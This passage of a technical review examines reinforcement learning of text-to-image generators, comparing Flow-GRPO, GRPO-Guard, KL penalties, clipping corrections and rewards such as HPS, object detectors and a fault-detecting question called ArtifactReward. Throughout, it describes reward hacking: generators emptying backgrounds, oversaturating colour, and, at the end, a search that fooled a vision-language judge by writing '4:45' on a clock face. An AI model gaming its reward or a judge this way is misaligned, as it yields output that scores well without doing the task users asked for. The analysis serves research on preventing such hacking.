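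- books: 1 − |3 − 1| / 1 = −1
- laptops: 1 − |2 − 1| / 1 = 0
- reward: (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5

A picture with no book and no laptop, such as a blank canvas, scores 0 for each object and 0 overall. The picture of a study with three books and two laptops passes the benchmark but gets a negative score in training.

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of two trains" and the picture shows two trains at the platform and a third in the distance. The picture fails under the official rule as well, because this is a counting prompt. The training reward is 0.5, the same as for a picture with only one train. With four trains the reward is 0, and with five it is −0.5, which is lower than for a picture with no trains. The reward has no term for the background itself, but it penalises any background that contains more of what the prompt named.

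Zhang and Liu found extra objects in 13% of the base model's pictures and in under 3% of each trained checkpoint's. Extra objects were most common on prompts for two objects, where 78% of the base model's pictures passed the official rule but only 50% passed the exact one. So more than half of the pictures that failed the exact rule contained everything the prompt mentioned plus something else. After Flow-GRPO, 99% passed the official rule and 95% passed the exact one.

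Training removed most of the surplus objects. It may also have emptied the scenes because this helped to avoid such objects, though Zhang and Liu don't draw that inference. The explanation is plausible, because a shelf is a likely place for a second book, and a restaurant table for a second wine glass. A generator that stops drawing shelves and restaurants is therefore less likely to add one. Crowded pictures carry another risk, because the detector tends to report too many low-confidence boxes when several objects of one kind are present. Counting prompts use a higher confidence threshold to deal with this, but other prompts don't.

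Still, exact counting can't be the whole explanation. It applies only to the kinds of object in the prompt, so a mountain or a row of houses behind the trains doesn't lower the score, and 87% of the base model's pictures already had no surplus object. It also doesn't explain the loss of shading and texture, since a drawing of one book and a photograph of one book both count as one book. Training two copies of a generator, one under each rule, and comparing their backgrounds would show how much exact counting contributes.

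Position prompts may contribute more to the empty scenes. They made up 41% of the prompts in Flow-GRPO's object training and often call for arrangements that the base model rarely produces. When asked for a dog to the right of a tie, the base model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures and the requested arrangement in none. When asked for a book above a laptop, it drew the book lying on the laptop, often hiding the laptop.

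Zhang and Liu report that, after training with a KL penalty, the model drew the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition whatever noise it started from. Without the penalty, every picture had the same pale background. Separating the objects may explain the plain background. A dog wearing a tie suggests a setting, such as a portrait or a party, but it is harder to think of a scene in which a tie hangs in mid-air next to a dog, and a blank wall avoids the need for one. This explanation goes a step beyond the evidence, because the pictures don't show which part of the reward produced the background.

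The sameness wasn't limited to position prompts. Zhang and Liu used an image-recognition network to measure how much pictures made from the same prompt differ. On a sample of 200 prompts, the average distance between pictures fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Failed pictures vary a lot, so we would expect some drop when a model stops failing, but the distance among correct pictures alone still fell from 0.34 to 0.24.

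### What the generator learned

For all that, the model did get better at what the reward measures. Under the exact rule, success on position prompts rose from 16% of pictures to 94%, and under the official rule from 23% to 96%. To find out how much of such a gain was already within the base model's reach, Zhang and Liu asked how often it would succeed if it had several attempts. If m of n pictures for a prompt are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct picture among k of them is

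pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 5 correct pictures out of 32, for example, pass@1 is 0.16 and pass@8 is 0.79.

Given 32 attempts, the base model could already draw a correct picture for almost every prompt about single objects, pairs of objects, counting or colours. One picture from the trained model was as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 from the base model, but training barely changed the share of prompts solved within 32 attempts. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening, meaning that the trained model often drew correct pictures that the base model had drawn only some of the time.

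On position prompts, by contrast, the trained model solved 94% with one attempt at each, while the base model solved 89% with 128. The trained model also got 93% on the 31 position prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 attempts, which Zhang and Liu call unlocking. The gain on those 31 prompts came from placing the objects correctly, not just from drawing them. In the larger set of 128 attempts, the base model placed the objects correctly in only 5% of the pictures where it had drawn both, compared with 98% for the trained model. Prompts for two objects in two different colours showed some of each effect.

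Unlocking needs an explanation because Flow-GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and these groups contain no image with the correct arrangement. The model can still learn something about counting from such a group, since an image with both objects drawn once in the wrong arrangement scores 0.75, while a missing or duplicated object lowers the reward to one third. Zhang and Liu propose that the model learns the arrangement from other prompts. All prompts share the same weights, so learning to put a cup to the left of one thing helps the model put a carrot to the left of another. They tested predictions of this account but did not directly measure the overlap between the updates.

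The distinction matters for detail because sharpening has a substitute that leaves the generator unchanged. A developer can generate eight pictures with the base model and keep the one the detector scores highest, which takes eight times as much computation as generating one. Zhang and Liu calculate that this recovers 90% of Flow-GRPO's gain on the five skills other than position, but only 41% on position prompts. The pictures would keep the base model's textures and most of its backgrounds, though selection under the exact rule would still favour pictures without a second book on the shelf.

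Position therefore seems to need a lot of training. In a smaller run using only position prompts, Zhang and Liu followed 59 test prompts whose objects had all appeared in training. Success rose from 17% to 24% after 26,000 generated pictures, with little progress on the 13 prompts that the base model had never solved. By 78,000 pictures, success had reached 53%, and the model had solved 11 of those 13 prompts at least three times in 32 attempts. Prompts with unfamiliar objects lagged behind. This was one run on one GPU, so the exact timing means little, but the order of the gains is a problem for anyone who hopes to save the scenery by stopping early. The model would miss most of the improvement on prompts it could already sometimes solve, and nearly all of the improvement on prompts it had never solved, which selecting the best of the base model's pictures can't replace.

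The same detector supplied the reward and scored all these results, and no human checked them, so the individual percentages may be inaccurate. Detector error is unlikely to explain a rise from 16% to 94%, however, because the published examples clearly show the dog and the tie side by side.

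## Two restraints on training, and the same score with and without them

Stopping training early would preserve some scenery but lose most of the improvement on position prompts. The alternative is to train for as long as the task needs, under some restraint. Flow-GRPO's objective includes two restraints, the KL penalty and clipping. Researchers have trained the same generators to nearly the same score with and without the KL penalty, and with ordinary and corrected clipping, but the resulting pictures differ a great deal.

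### The KL penalty

Jie Liu, Gongye Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Flow-GRPO*, reported "very little reward hacking". They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the object reward and on the text reward, once with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.04) and once without. They checked quality with DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to either reward, and several automatic raters. One rater, DeQA, is a vision-language model that rates how badly distortions, damaged texture and similar low-level faults affect an image. Another, the aesthetic score, predicts how attractive people would find the image.

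| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 objects, 0.59 text | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Objects, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

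The two object models have the same GenEval score, but their DeQA ratings are 1.24 points apart. ImageReward fell to half the base model's value in the model trained without the penalty and rose above the base value in the model trained with it. The text models show the same pattern with smaller differences. No detector or OCR program had rewarded pictures for the DrawBench prompts, so the damage in the unpenalised models had spread well beyond the tasks they were trained on.

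The penalised models in the table reached the same scores as the unpenalised ones, so in these runs the penalty didn't prevent damage merely by slowing training down. Jie Liu and colleagues also say that the penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping, though it does require longer training to reach the same reward.

The penalised run reached 0.95 with its DeQA rating almost intact, so most of the damage that these raters measure was avoidable. This is better evidence that training loses detail as a side effect than that it works against detail, although a strong enough penalty could also hold back a mild bias against detail.

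However, none of the raters measures whether the background is still there. DeQA measures rendering faults, and a picture of a cleanly drawn dog in front of a white wall may have none. All four trained models, including the penalised ones, have lower aesthetic scores than the base model. Jie Liu and colleagues also tested the penalised object model on T2I-CompBench++, another benchmark of prompts about objects and their properties. It improved in six of the seven categories and fell from 0.734 to 0.724 in the other, texture. They acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs occasionally on certain prompts.

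Wang and Yu (2025), a separate group, confirmed in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* that the penalty matters on the object task. They report that leaving it out led to significant degradation or collapse, both with Flow-GRPO and with their own version. This barely shows in their GenEval scores, where Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it. They still left the penalty out of most of their other experiments because it slowed training. That choice is understandable when the published result is the reward, and it may be one reason unpenalised runs are so common in this literature.

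### Why the score can stay the same

A formula that Wang and colleagues use as the starting point for GDRO shows what a KL penalty should do in the ideal case. Suppose the generator could learn any distribution of pictures at all. The distribution that best balances reward r against distance from the base model is then

π\*(x | c) = π_base(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

where x is a picture, c the prompt, β the strength of the penalty, and Z(c) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each picture keeps its probability under the base model, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two pictures with the same reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. If the base model drew a bear in a forest clearing twice as often as a bear on white, and both pass, the ideal trained model would do so too.

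This also limits the effect of a biased reward. In the earlier invented example, detailed pictures passed 90% of the time and flat ones 98%, and training without a penalty kept shifting the generator towards flat pictures. With a penalty, the shift eventually stops. Even if β is so small that almost every picture passes, the flat share rises only from 50% to about 52% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90)).

Under the exact rule, all correct pictures for a prompt have the same reward, so an ideal penalised model should draw correct pictures about as varied as the base model's. But Zhang and Liu measured a checkpoint trained with the penalty, and it had lost about a third of its variety overall and nearly as much among correct pictures. Among correct pictures, the loss was largest on counting prompts, where the average distance between pictures fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and smallest on single objects, where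 it fell from 0.30 to 0.24. The network uses the same weights for every prompt and can't adjust the odds of each picture separately, which may explain much of the difference from the ideal model.

The penalty also restricts some denoising steps more than others. The formula that Jie Liu and colleagues give for the divergence at each step, combined with their noise schedule, implies that the penalty for a given change in velocity is proportional to the share of picture in the mixture divided by the share of noise. A change is penalized 81 times as heavily when the mixture is 90% picture as when it is 90% noise. The pull of the reward is also stronger at late steps, but only by a factor of 9. The penalty should therefore protect texture, which the late steps fill in, better than layout, which the early steps settle. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain how a model could render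 cleanly while repeating one composition.

### What the released checkpoints draw

The penalised checkpoint that Zhang and Liu examined nearly fits that description, since it repeats layouts on plain backgrounds for position prompts. So images can lose much of their scenery and still get the high DeQA rating in the table above.

The checkpoint trained without the penalty is worse, producing a pale background and near-identical compositions for all kinds of prompts. Zhang and Liu measured variety only for the base model and the penalised checkpoint, so the comparison between the two trained checkpoints relies on the published pictures.

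Under the exact rule, 91% of the penalised checkpoint's pictures are correct overall, compared with 92% of the unpenalised checkpoint's. But their success rates differ by more than 10 percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts, with the unpenalised checkpoint ahead on 62 and behind on 55.

Some of the gains of the model trained without the penalty are on prompts that neither the base model nor the penalised one ever solved. For "a purple bear", both of those models draw a purple toy. The object detector has a separate category for teddy bears and classifies the toy as one, so all 32 pictures fail. Without the penalty, the model draws an animal and all 32 pass. Likewise, "a brown orange" goes from 0 passes to 31 because the model switches to a dried slice. In these cases the penalty preserved the base model's interpretation of the phrase, which the reward counted as wrong. An animal is arguably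 the better answer to "a purple bear", so the penalty does make the model less correct here, but the unpenalised model's bear also has the pale background.

Other prompts got worse without the penalty. The base model drew "a white sandwich" correctly in 9 of 32 attempts, the penalised model in 27 and the unpenalised model in 1. For "a cow and a horse" the numbers are 9, 30 and 3. Training without the penalty left ten prompts more than 10 points below the base model, and training with it left one. When nearly all pictures for a prompt share one composition, they tend to pass or fail together, which makes the unpenalised model unreliable even by the standard it was trained on.

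A developer can also move a model back towards the base model after training. Flow-GRPO stores its changes to the model in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the originals, and Zhang and Liu tried scaling this adapter down. At full strength, 92% of pictures were correct, compared with 51% for the base model. At three quarters strength, 87% were correct, and at half strength, 77%. They measured only whether the pictures were correct, so we don't know whether the scenery returns as the adapter is scaled down, though it would take little work to find out.

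### Clipping that never touches high-scoring pictures

*GRPO-Guard* attributes much of the problem to the other restraint, clipping, which should stop a round of training from pushing any step's probability too far in either direction. According to the paper, clipping works in only one direction in image models.

The argument starts from how a denoising step is drawn. The model that generates the training pictures predicts a centre μ, and the program adds random noise, so the step lands at μ + s·z, where z is standard random noise and s is the noise level for that step. After an update, the model predicts a different centre, μ + d. The ratio ρ compares the probability of the step actually taken under the new centre with its probability under the old one. Both probabilities come from bell curves of width s, so

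log ρ = −‖s·z − d‖² / (2s²) + ‖s·z‖² / (2s²) = (z · d) / s − ‖d‖² / (2s²)

The first term is as often positive as negative and averages zero. The second term can't be positive, and it grows with the distance the centre has moved. The average of log ρ is therefore below zero whenever the model has changed at all, so more than half of the ratios are below 1.

How much this matters depends on how far the centre has moved. If it has moved by a tenth of s, 52% of ratios are below 1, which is hardly a bias, but the share rises to 84% if it has moved by twice s. The formula doesn't show which case applies in training, so the paper's count of clipped steps is the more important evidence. In Flow-GRPO's runs, no ratio passed the upper limit of 1 + ε at any denoising step. Many fell below the lower limit of 1 − ε, but only at the last step recorded.

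The upper limit restrains updates towards high-scoring pictures, and the lower limit restrains updates away from low-scoring ones. If no ratio reaches the upper limit, training reinforces high-scoring pictures without restraint, while the lower limit still restrains updates away from low-scoring ones. High-scoring pictures include silhouettes that pass the object check and signs that fill the frame.

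The spread of log ρ is ‖d‖/s, so a movement of a given size produces more extreme ratios at late steps, where s is small, than at early ones. A single clipping range therefore can't suit both, and clipping hardly ever applied at the early steps, which determine the layout.

### Correcting the clipping

GRPO-Guard makes two corrections. The first replaces log ρ with

log ρ′ = s · ( log ρ + ‖d‖² / (2s²) ) = z · d

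Adding back the second term removes the bias, and multiplying by s removes the direct effect of the noise level on the spread. Ratios then pass the upper and lower limits about equally often, and they do so at every denoising step.

The second correction evens out how much each step changes the weights. In Flow-GRPO, this effect varies by a factor of about 20 across steps and is largest at the late ones. After the first correction, it still depends on the length of each step, so GRPO-Guard divides each step's contribution by that length. This reduces the variation to a factor of about 2.5, and no single noise level dominates training.

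The paper compares each method with its corrected version after the same number of training steps. The gold average in the table combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, each divided by the base model's score, so the base model scores 1.

| Generator and reward | Method | Trained score, uncorrected | Trained score, corrected | Gold average, uncorrected | Gold average, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
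| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, objects | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-dev, objects | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With FLUX.1-dev, the correction recovered nearly all of the loss, or more than all of it, on both rewards. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it did the same on the text reward but recovered only about a third of the loss on the object reward. That object-reward run is the hardest test because it was the longest, at 1,860 steps, and reached the highest object score. Its ImageReward score barely rose, from 0.85 without the correction to 0.87 with it, compared with 1.06 for the base model.

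The KL penalty seems to protect more than corrected clipping in this case. Jie Liu and colleagues used the penalty to train the same generator on the same reward to the same score of 0.95, and the UnifiedReward rating ended 5% above the base model's. With corrected clipping and no penalty, it ended 3% below. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different test prompts.

The corrections may not account for all of the gain in the table. The corrected runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used a third of the baseline's learning rate, and those on FLUX.1-dev used two thirds, along with a much narrower clipping range. Some adjustment was unavoidable because the corrections change the size of both the ratios and the updates. But a lower learning rate can preserve quality by itself. Training a baseline at the lower rate until it reached the same score would have separated the two effects.

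*GRPO-Guard* does test its separate parts, using the text reward with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Removing the bias alone greatly reduced the fall in the gold score. Evening out the spread reduced it further but slightly slowed the rise of the text score. The paper also tested the step weighting from TempFlow-GRPO, another variant of the method. With that weighting, training went much faster, but over-optimisation began much earlier.

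People also compared pictures from the uncorrected and corrected models, with 100 pairs on the object and text tasks. They clearly preferred the corrected models for image quality and overall quality. The paper does not report a clear preference on the third criterion, match to the prompt. These preferences support the automatic gold scores, but the uncorrected models were trained without a KL penalty, so the comparison shows only that the correction is better than no effective restraint.

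The paper's supplement compares the two restraints on the text reward. It reports that a KL penalty of 0.04 substantially slowed Flow-GRPO's improvement, while GRPO-Guard was faster and more stable. With the penalty added to both, GRPO-Guard still did better than Flow-GRPO. The supplement attributes this to the penalty resisting every change throughout training, whereas corrected clipping cuts off only the updates that go too far. The test covers only lettering, where the correction was already strong. A test on the object reward, where the correction recovered a third of the loss, would have been more informative.

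*UniGRPO* (2026) combines the corrected ratio with a KL term, treating the two as complements. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the bias comes with bell-curve steps but argues that re-centring the ratio treats a symptom. Each ratio depends on the particular noise z drawn for that step, so it's an unreliable guide to how far the model has moved. The actual divergence is ‖d‖²/(2s²), which training can compute from predictions it already makes. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if the divergence is over a threshold and the update would take the model further away. In the paper's example pictures from FLUX.1-dev, this preserves noticeably more quality than GRPO-Guard does at competitive accuracy, which suggests that corrected clipping still leaves visible damage.

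### Where in denoising the scene disappears

*GRPO-Guard* also shows an over-optimised model's predictions of the final image at successive stages of denoising. Each prediction follows from the velocity the model predicts at that stage. A base model's early predictions should be blurry, since they average over all the images that the noise could still become.

The over-optimised model's early guesses are already simple and uniform. They typically show the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, without the surroundings. The model seems to settle on a layout too soon. In the late stages, it no longer sharpens fine detail as the base model does, and leftover noise and artefacts remain in the finished picture.

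These two failures could produce both symptoms. If the early steps lay out only the subjects, the later steps receive a mixture with no street or forest in it and have little chance of adding one. The subject can then fill the remaining space, which under a text reward means larger letters. If the late steps stop adding detail, fur and brickwork stay flat no matter how good the layout is. The two failures can also occur to different degrees, which would explain why some pictures have an oversized subject with its texture intact and others have a flat subject of ordinary size.

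The paper takes the pictures as support for its account of clipping, since updates from high-scoring pictures were not clipped at any stage. The pictures fit that account, but they would look much the same if keeping the surroundings did not raise the reward.

Another reason for the late failure is the way Flow-GRPO makes its training pictures. To save time, it generates them in 10 steps instead of the 40 used for testing. Jie Liu and colleagues note that these pictures have colour drift and blurred fine detail, but found that training still worked well because comparisons within a group gave a useful signal. Wang and Yu found that the program also adds more noise at each step than it removes to compensate, and the excess builds up into visible grain. Training therefore never gives the scorer pictures with the fine detail that the generator's finished pictures would have, so the scorer could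 hardly reward that detail even if it were designed to.

Wang and Yu changed the sampling so that the total noise stays on schedule and the training pictures come out clean. This sped up learning, but clean pictures were not enough to prevent the damage. On the object reward, the model still degraded or collapsed without a KL penalty.

### How common the damage is

Two papers with five authors in common seem to disagree about Flow-GRPO. Jie Liu and colleagues describe very little reward hacking with the method, while *GRPO-Guard* describes it as producing pictures that are unusable in practice. The difference lies mostly in the settings. The first claim refers to runs with a KL penalty, and every run in the main *GRPO-Guard* comparison left it out. When Jie Liu and colleagues left it out, they also found severe damage.

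The other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Wang and Yu saw degradation or collapse on the object reward without the penalty. Zhu and colleagues report that text rewards harm image quality even with a penalty of 0.04. The penalised checkpoint that Zhang and Liu studied produces plain backgrounds on position prompts and has a third less variety. Together, the evidence suggests that long runs without the penalty typically cause severe damage, and that a well-chosen penalty reduces the damage to a level that doesn't show up in general quality ratings but that people can see in side-by-side pictures.

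The severe damage that Wang and colleagues found on FLUX.1-dev is harder to interpret, because they don't specify whether their Flow-GRPO runs used the penalty. If they didn't use it, their results agree with everyone else's. If they did, the value of 0.04 that was tuned on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gives much less protection on FLUX.1-dev. Nobody has published a comparison of FLUX.1-dev trained on both rewards with and without the penalty, which would settle the question.

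Faulty clipping can't be the whole cause either, because DiffusionNFT has no such ratios to clip and has also produced white backgrounds. Its white backgrounds must come from what the reward leaves out, from how the generator's shared weights change, or from both.

### A restraint leaves the reward as it was

Both restraints limit how the generator changes during training, but neither changes how its images are scored. A bear in a clearing and a brown silhouette still score 1 each, with or without the penalty. The penalty can preserve only what the base model already did, so the forest stays because the base model drew forests. It can't reward better scenery, and it discourages useful changes, such as following the prompt "a purple bear" more closely, in the same way as harmful ones.

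Clipping protects less over a long run because, even when corrected, it doesn't limit the total distance from the base model. It makes each round's move smaller and better balanced, but if flat pictures pass slightly more often than detailed ones, each move still takes the model towards flat pictures. This may be why the correction helped least in the longest run.

*GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that its correction can't fully eliminate reward hacking that comes from the gap between the reward and real quality. It suggests using larger reward models that judge pictures more fully. These would take a lot of compute because the scorer has to rate every picture in every group, and the paper leaves the design of a comprehensive and efficient scorer to future research.

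## One model trained on four rewards, and faults that scorers rate as ties

A restraint can slow the loss of detail, but a developer has to change the reward to make training favour better pictures. Hong and colleagues show how much the choice of reward matters. They trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, on four different rewards with the same prompts, so most of the difference between the resulting models should come from the scorers. Janus-Pro has no denoising steps, so uneven clipping across those steps can't explain how training changed it.

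### Vivid colour or simple scenes

The prompts came from the 6,786 assembled for *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), many of which describe combinations of objects, colours, textures and positions. Hong and colleagues trained versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters (1B and 7B) for about 3,000 steps. The first reward was the preference scorer HPS. The second came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects named in a text. The third came from ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer yes if a picture matches its prompt perfectly and no otherwise. The fourth combined HPS with the detector.

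Jiang and colleagues describe how such scorers produce a reward. With the detector, a picture normally earns the share of the requested objects that the program finds. If the prompt specifies numbers, only objects with exactly the right count earn credit. If it specifies a position, the reward is

r = 0.6 · S + 0.4 · F

where F is the share of objects found and S is 1 if they are far enough apart in the right direction, and 0 if the direction is wrong. The ORM reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Neither formula includes the surroundings unless the prompt mentions them.

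Hong and colleagues tracked other scores during training, including DeQA and the aesthetic score, and also inspected the pictures.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, ORM | Oversaturated colour, dramatic lighting, rich backgrounds |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects, flatter and less varied |
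| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Much the same as with the detector |
| HPS and detector | Steadier, moderate gains | No clear overall pattern | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

The HPS charts stop at step 1,200 because the scores collapsed soon afterwards. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (which also measures how well an image matches its prompt) didn't rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

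The HPS model's rich backgrounds show that reinforcement learning doesn't always empty the scene. The detector draws boxes and the ORM answers a question about the whole picture, yet both led to simple scenes centred on the objects. A quirk of object detectors, such as extra boxes in crowded pictures, therefore can't explain both results. Both rewards check whether the picture contains what the prompt named. Hong and colleagues judged simplicity by eye, so the experiment doesn't show how much scenery each model lost.

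A human study by Jiang and colleagues shows that a model can score higher on matching the prompt yet produce less appealing pictures. They also trained a version of Janus-Pro with a reward from a visual question-answering model, which answered a short question about each object, such as "a red dog?". On the object benchmark T2I-CompBench, this version beat their final one, trained on three rewards together, in four of six categories. Eight graduate students then ranked pictures from four trained models by visual appeal alone, with 3 points for first place and none for last. The final version averaged 2.06 points and the question-answering version 0.22, so the students must have ranked the latter last most of the time.

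### A test with 202 pairs of pictures

Hong and colleagues found that the trained models also drew distorted objects under all four rewards, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers rate such faulty pictures lower, they assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, and people had judged one sound and the other faulty. A scorer's accuracy is its average over all pairs, with 1 point for rating the sound picture higher, half a point for a tie and none for rating the faulty one higher.

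| Scorer | Accuracy | Tie | Preferred the sound picture | Preferred the faulty picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 | 133 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 | 86 | 24 |
| Detector | 58% | 143 | 46 | 13 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 | 39 | 14 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 | 108 | 94 |
| DeQA | 51% | 0 | 104 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 42% | 0 | 84 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 40% | 0 | 80 | 122 |

The detector gave both pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs, and ORM did so in 74%. The detector's ties are easy to explain because its reward comes from a few yes-or-no checks, and a racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket. ORM's reward is a probability and could take any value from 0 to 1, but the model is often so confident that it gives both pictures the same extreme score. In two of the four pairs that Hong and colleagues publish, both pictures scored 1.0, and in another both scored 0.0.

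HPS and the detector are close in the accuracy column for different reasons. HPS never gave a tie, but it was right in only 53% of pairs (108, when coin tosses would average 101). The detector often gave ties, but when it rated the two pictures differently, it scored the sound one higher 78% of the time (46 of 59 pairs). The aesthetic score and MANIQA, another automatic measure of image quality, did worse than chance, rating the faulty picture higher in 58% and 60% of pairs. A developer could not rely on either to catch distorted objects.

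### What ties and guesses do to training

Pictures with equal scores get equal advantages, so when the detector gives the same score to a picture without faults and one in which a person has three arms, its reward neither encourages nor discourages the extra arm. Faults can still become more common, but only as a side effect of other changes or because they happen to occur alongside something the detector checks.

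If a scorer never gives two pictures the same score, every group has winners and losers. One published pair shows a wooden table and a fabric hat. HPS gave the sound picture 0.2878 and the faulty one 0.2893. If the two formed a group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn this difference of 0.0015 into advantages of −1 and +1. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the scores were 0.2272 and 0.2896. That gap is about 40 times as large, but the advantages would again be −1 and +1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this problem illusory advantage. It instead compares the pictures in a group two at a time and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. This makes training less sensitive to small fluctuations in a score, but it still depends on the judge choosing the better picture.

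HPS gives the same picture the same score every time, so its mistakes aren't random noise that would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts and only slow training down. When its score doesn't reflect the fault, it must reflect something else about the picture, and training reinforces that instead. Strong colour is a likely candidate, judging by the HPS model's pictures. A modest KL penalty may be enough to hold back a fault that spreads only as a side effect, but here it would have to outweigh consistent pressure from the reward.

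The pairs test distorted structure, not missing detail or oversized subjects. The detector would presumably also give equal scores to a bear in a forest and a bear on plain white. But HPS might reliably score the forest higher, even though it barely distinguishes an undistorted racket from a bent one. Extending the result to lost detail would require repeating the test with pairs in which both pictures contain undistorted, correct objects and only one has a background.

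### A question that looks for faults

Hong and colleagues designed an extra reward, ArtifactReward, to penalise the faults that other scorers miss. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an existing vision-language model, without changing its weights. The program shows the model a picture, asks whether it contains unrealistic faults and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

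If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75. In the pair with the table and hat, the picture without the fault scored 0.91 and the faulty one scored 0.35.

About 200 labelled pictures were enough because the procedure used them only to improve the wording of the question. It starts with a plain question about unrealistic artefacts and collects the pictures that the vision-language model gets wrong. A language model then suggests what was wrong with the wording and writes new versions. The program scores each version by how much probability the vision-language model assigns to the correct labels, keeps the best few and repeats. One resulting question asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

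ArtifactReward scored the sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the faulty one higher in 39, with two ties, for an accuracy of 80%. Hong and colleagues don't rule out that the pictures used to tune the question overlap with these pairs. If they do, that figure is probably too high. Leaving out ties, ArtifactReward was right 81% of the time, hardly more than the detector and UnifiedReward, both at 78%. Its main advantage is that it gives a usable answer for nearly every pair.

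This matters most when ArtifactReward is added to a reward that often ties. If the detector gives every picture in a group the full score, ArtifactReward alone determines the advantages. The generator then learns to avoid faults from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

### More realism, sometimes at the cost of aesthetics

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the four original rewards and to the three-part reward from *T2I-R1*. They tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose 1,000 prompts require general knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the picture should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture for consistency with the intended meaning (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%). The table gives the realism and aesthetics ratings before and after adding ArtifactReward.

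| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
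| *T2I-R1* reward | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism and the overall score rose in all ten comparisons. Aesthetics fell in seven, including all six in which HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected trade-off, since ArtifactReward discourages exaggerated colour. Some of the fall may also come from HPS losing most of its influence, because ArtifactReward's scores differ much more between pictures than HPS's do. In a plain average, which is how Jiang and colleagues combine their rewards, the ArtifactReward difference of 0.57 between the two hat pictures would far outweigh the HPS difference of 0.0015.

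The table also suggests that training on these rewards does not always damage realism. GPT-4o rated every trained version of the 1B model as more realistic and more attractive than the base model, including the one trained on the detector alone. Training on HPS or the detector reduced realism only in the 7B model. The smaller model may have made more obvious mistakes, so that correcting them outweighed the damage, while the larger one may have had more realism to lose.

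Results on two other benchmarks mostly match those on WISE. On LMM4LMM, the combined rating for perception and match to the prompt rose in nine of ten comparisons. On EvalAlign's measure of how faithfully pictures represent reality, the 1B model trained on the detector scored 0.90 with ArtifactReward, up from 0.78. However, ArtifactReward and the judges in all three benchmarks are vision-language models, so they may overlook some of the same faults.

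The effect on scenery is less clear. Hong and colleagues report fewer faults, greater realism and more balanced colour, but they don't say whether backgrounds that the detector-trained model had simplified regained their detail. The tuned question gives little reason to expect that they did. A cleanly drawn bear on white has no blending errors, and the vision-language model could treat its flatness as a deliberate style. An empty background also contains nothing that could be malformed, so ArtifactReward might even score it higher than a detailed one.

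### Exploiting a fault detector

The vision-language model behind ArtifactReward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, was exploited in another experiment. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) searches for high-scoring pictures during generation, without retraining the generator. One prompt requested an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, and the reward came from asking Qwen whether the clock showed 4:45. The search found pictures with "4:45" written on the clock face, which earned high rewards.

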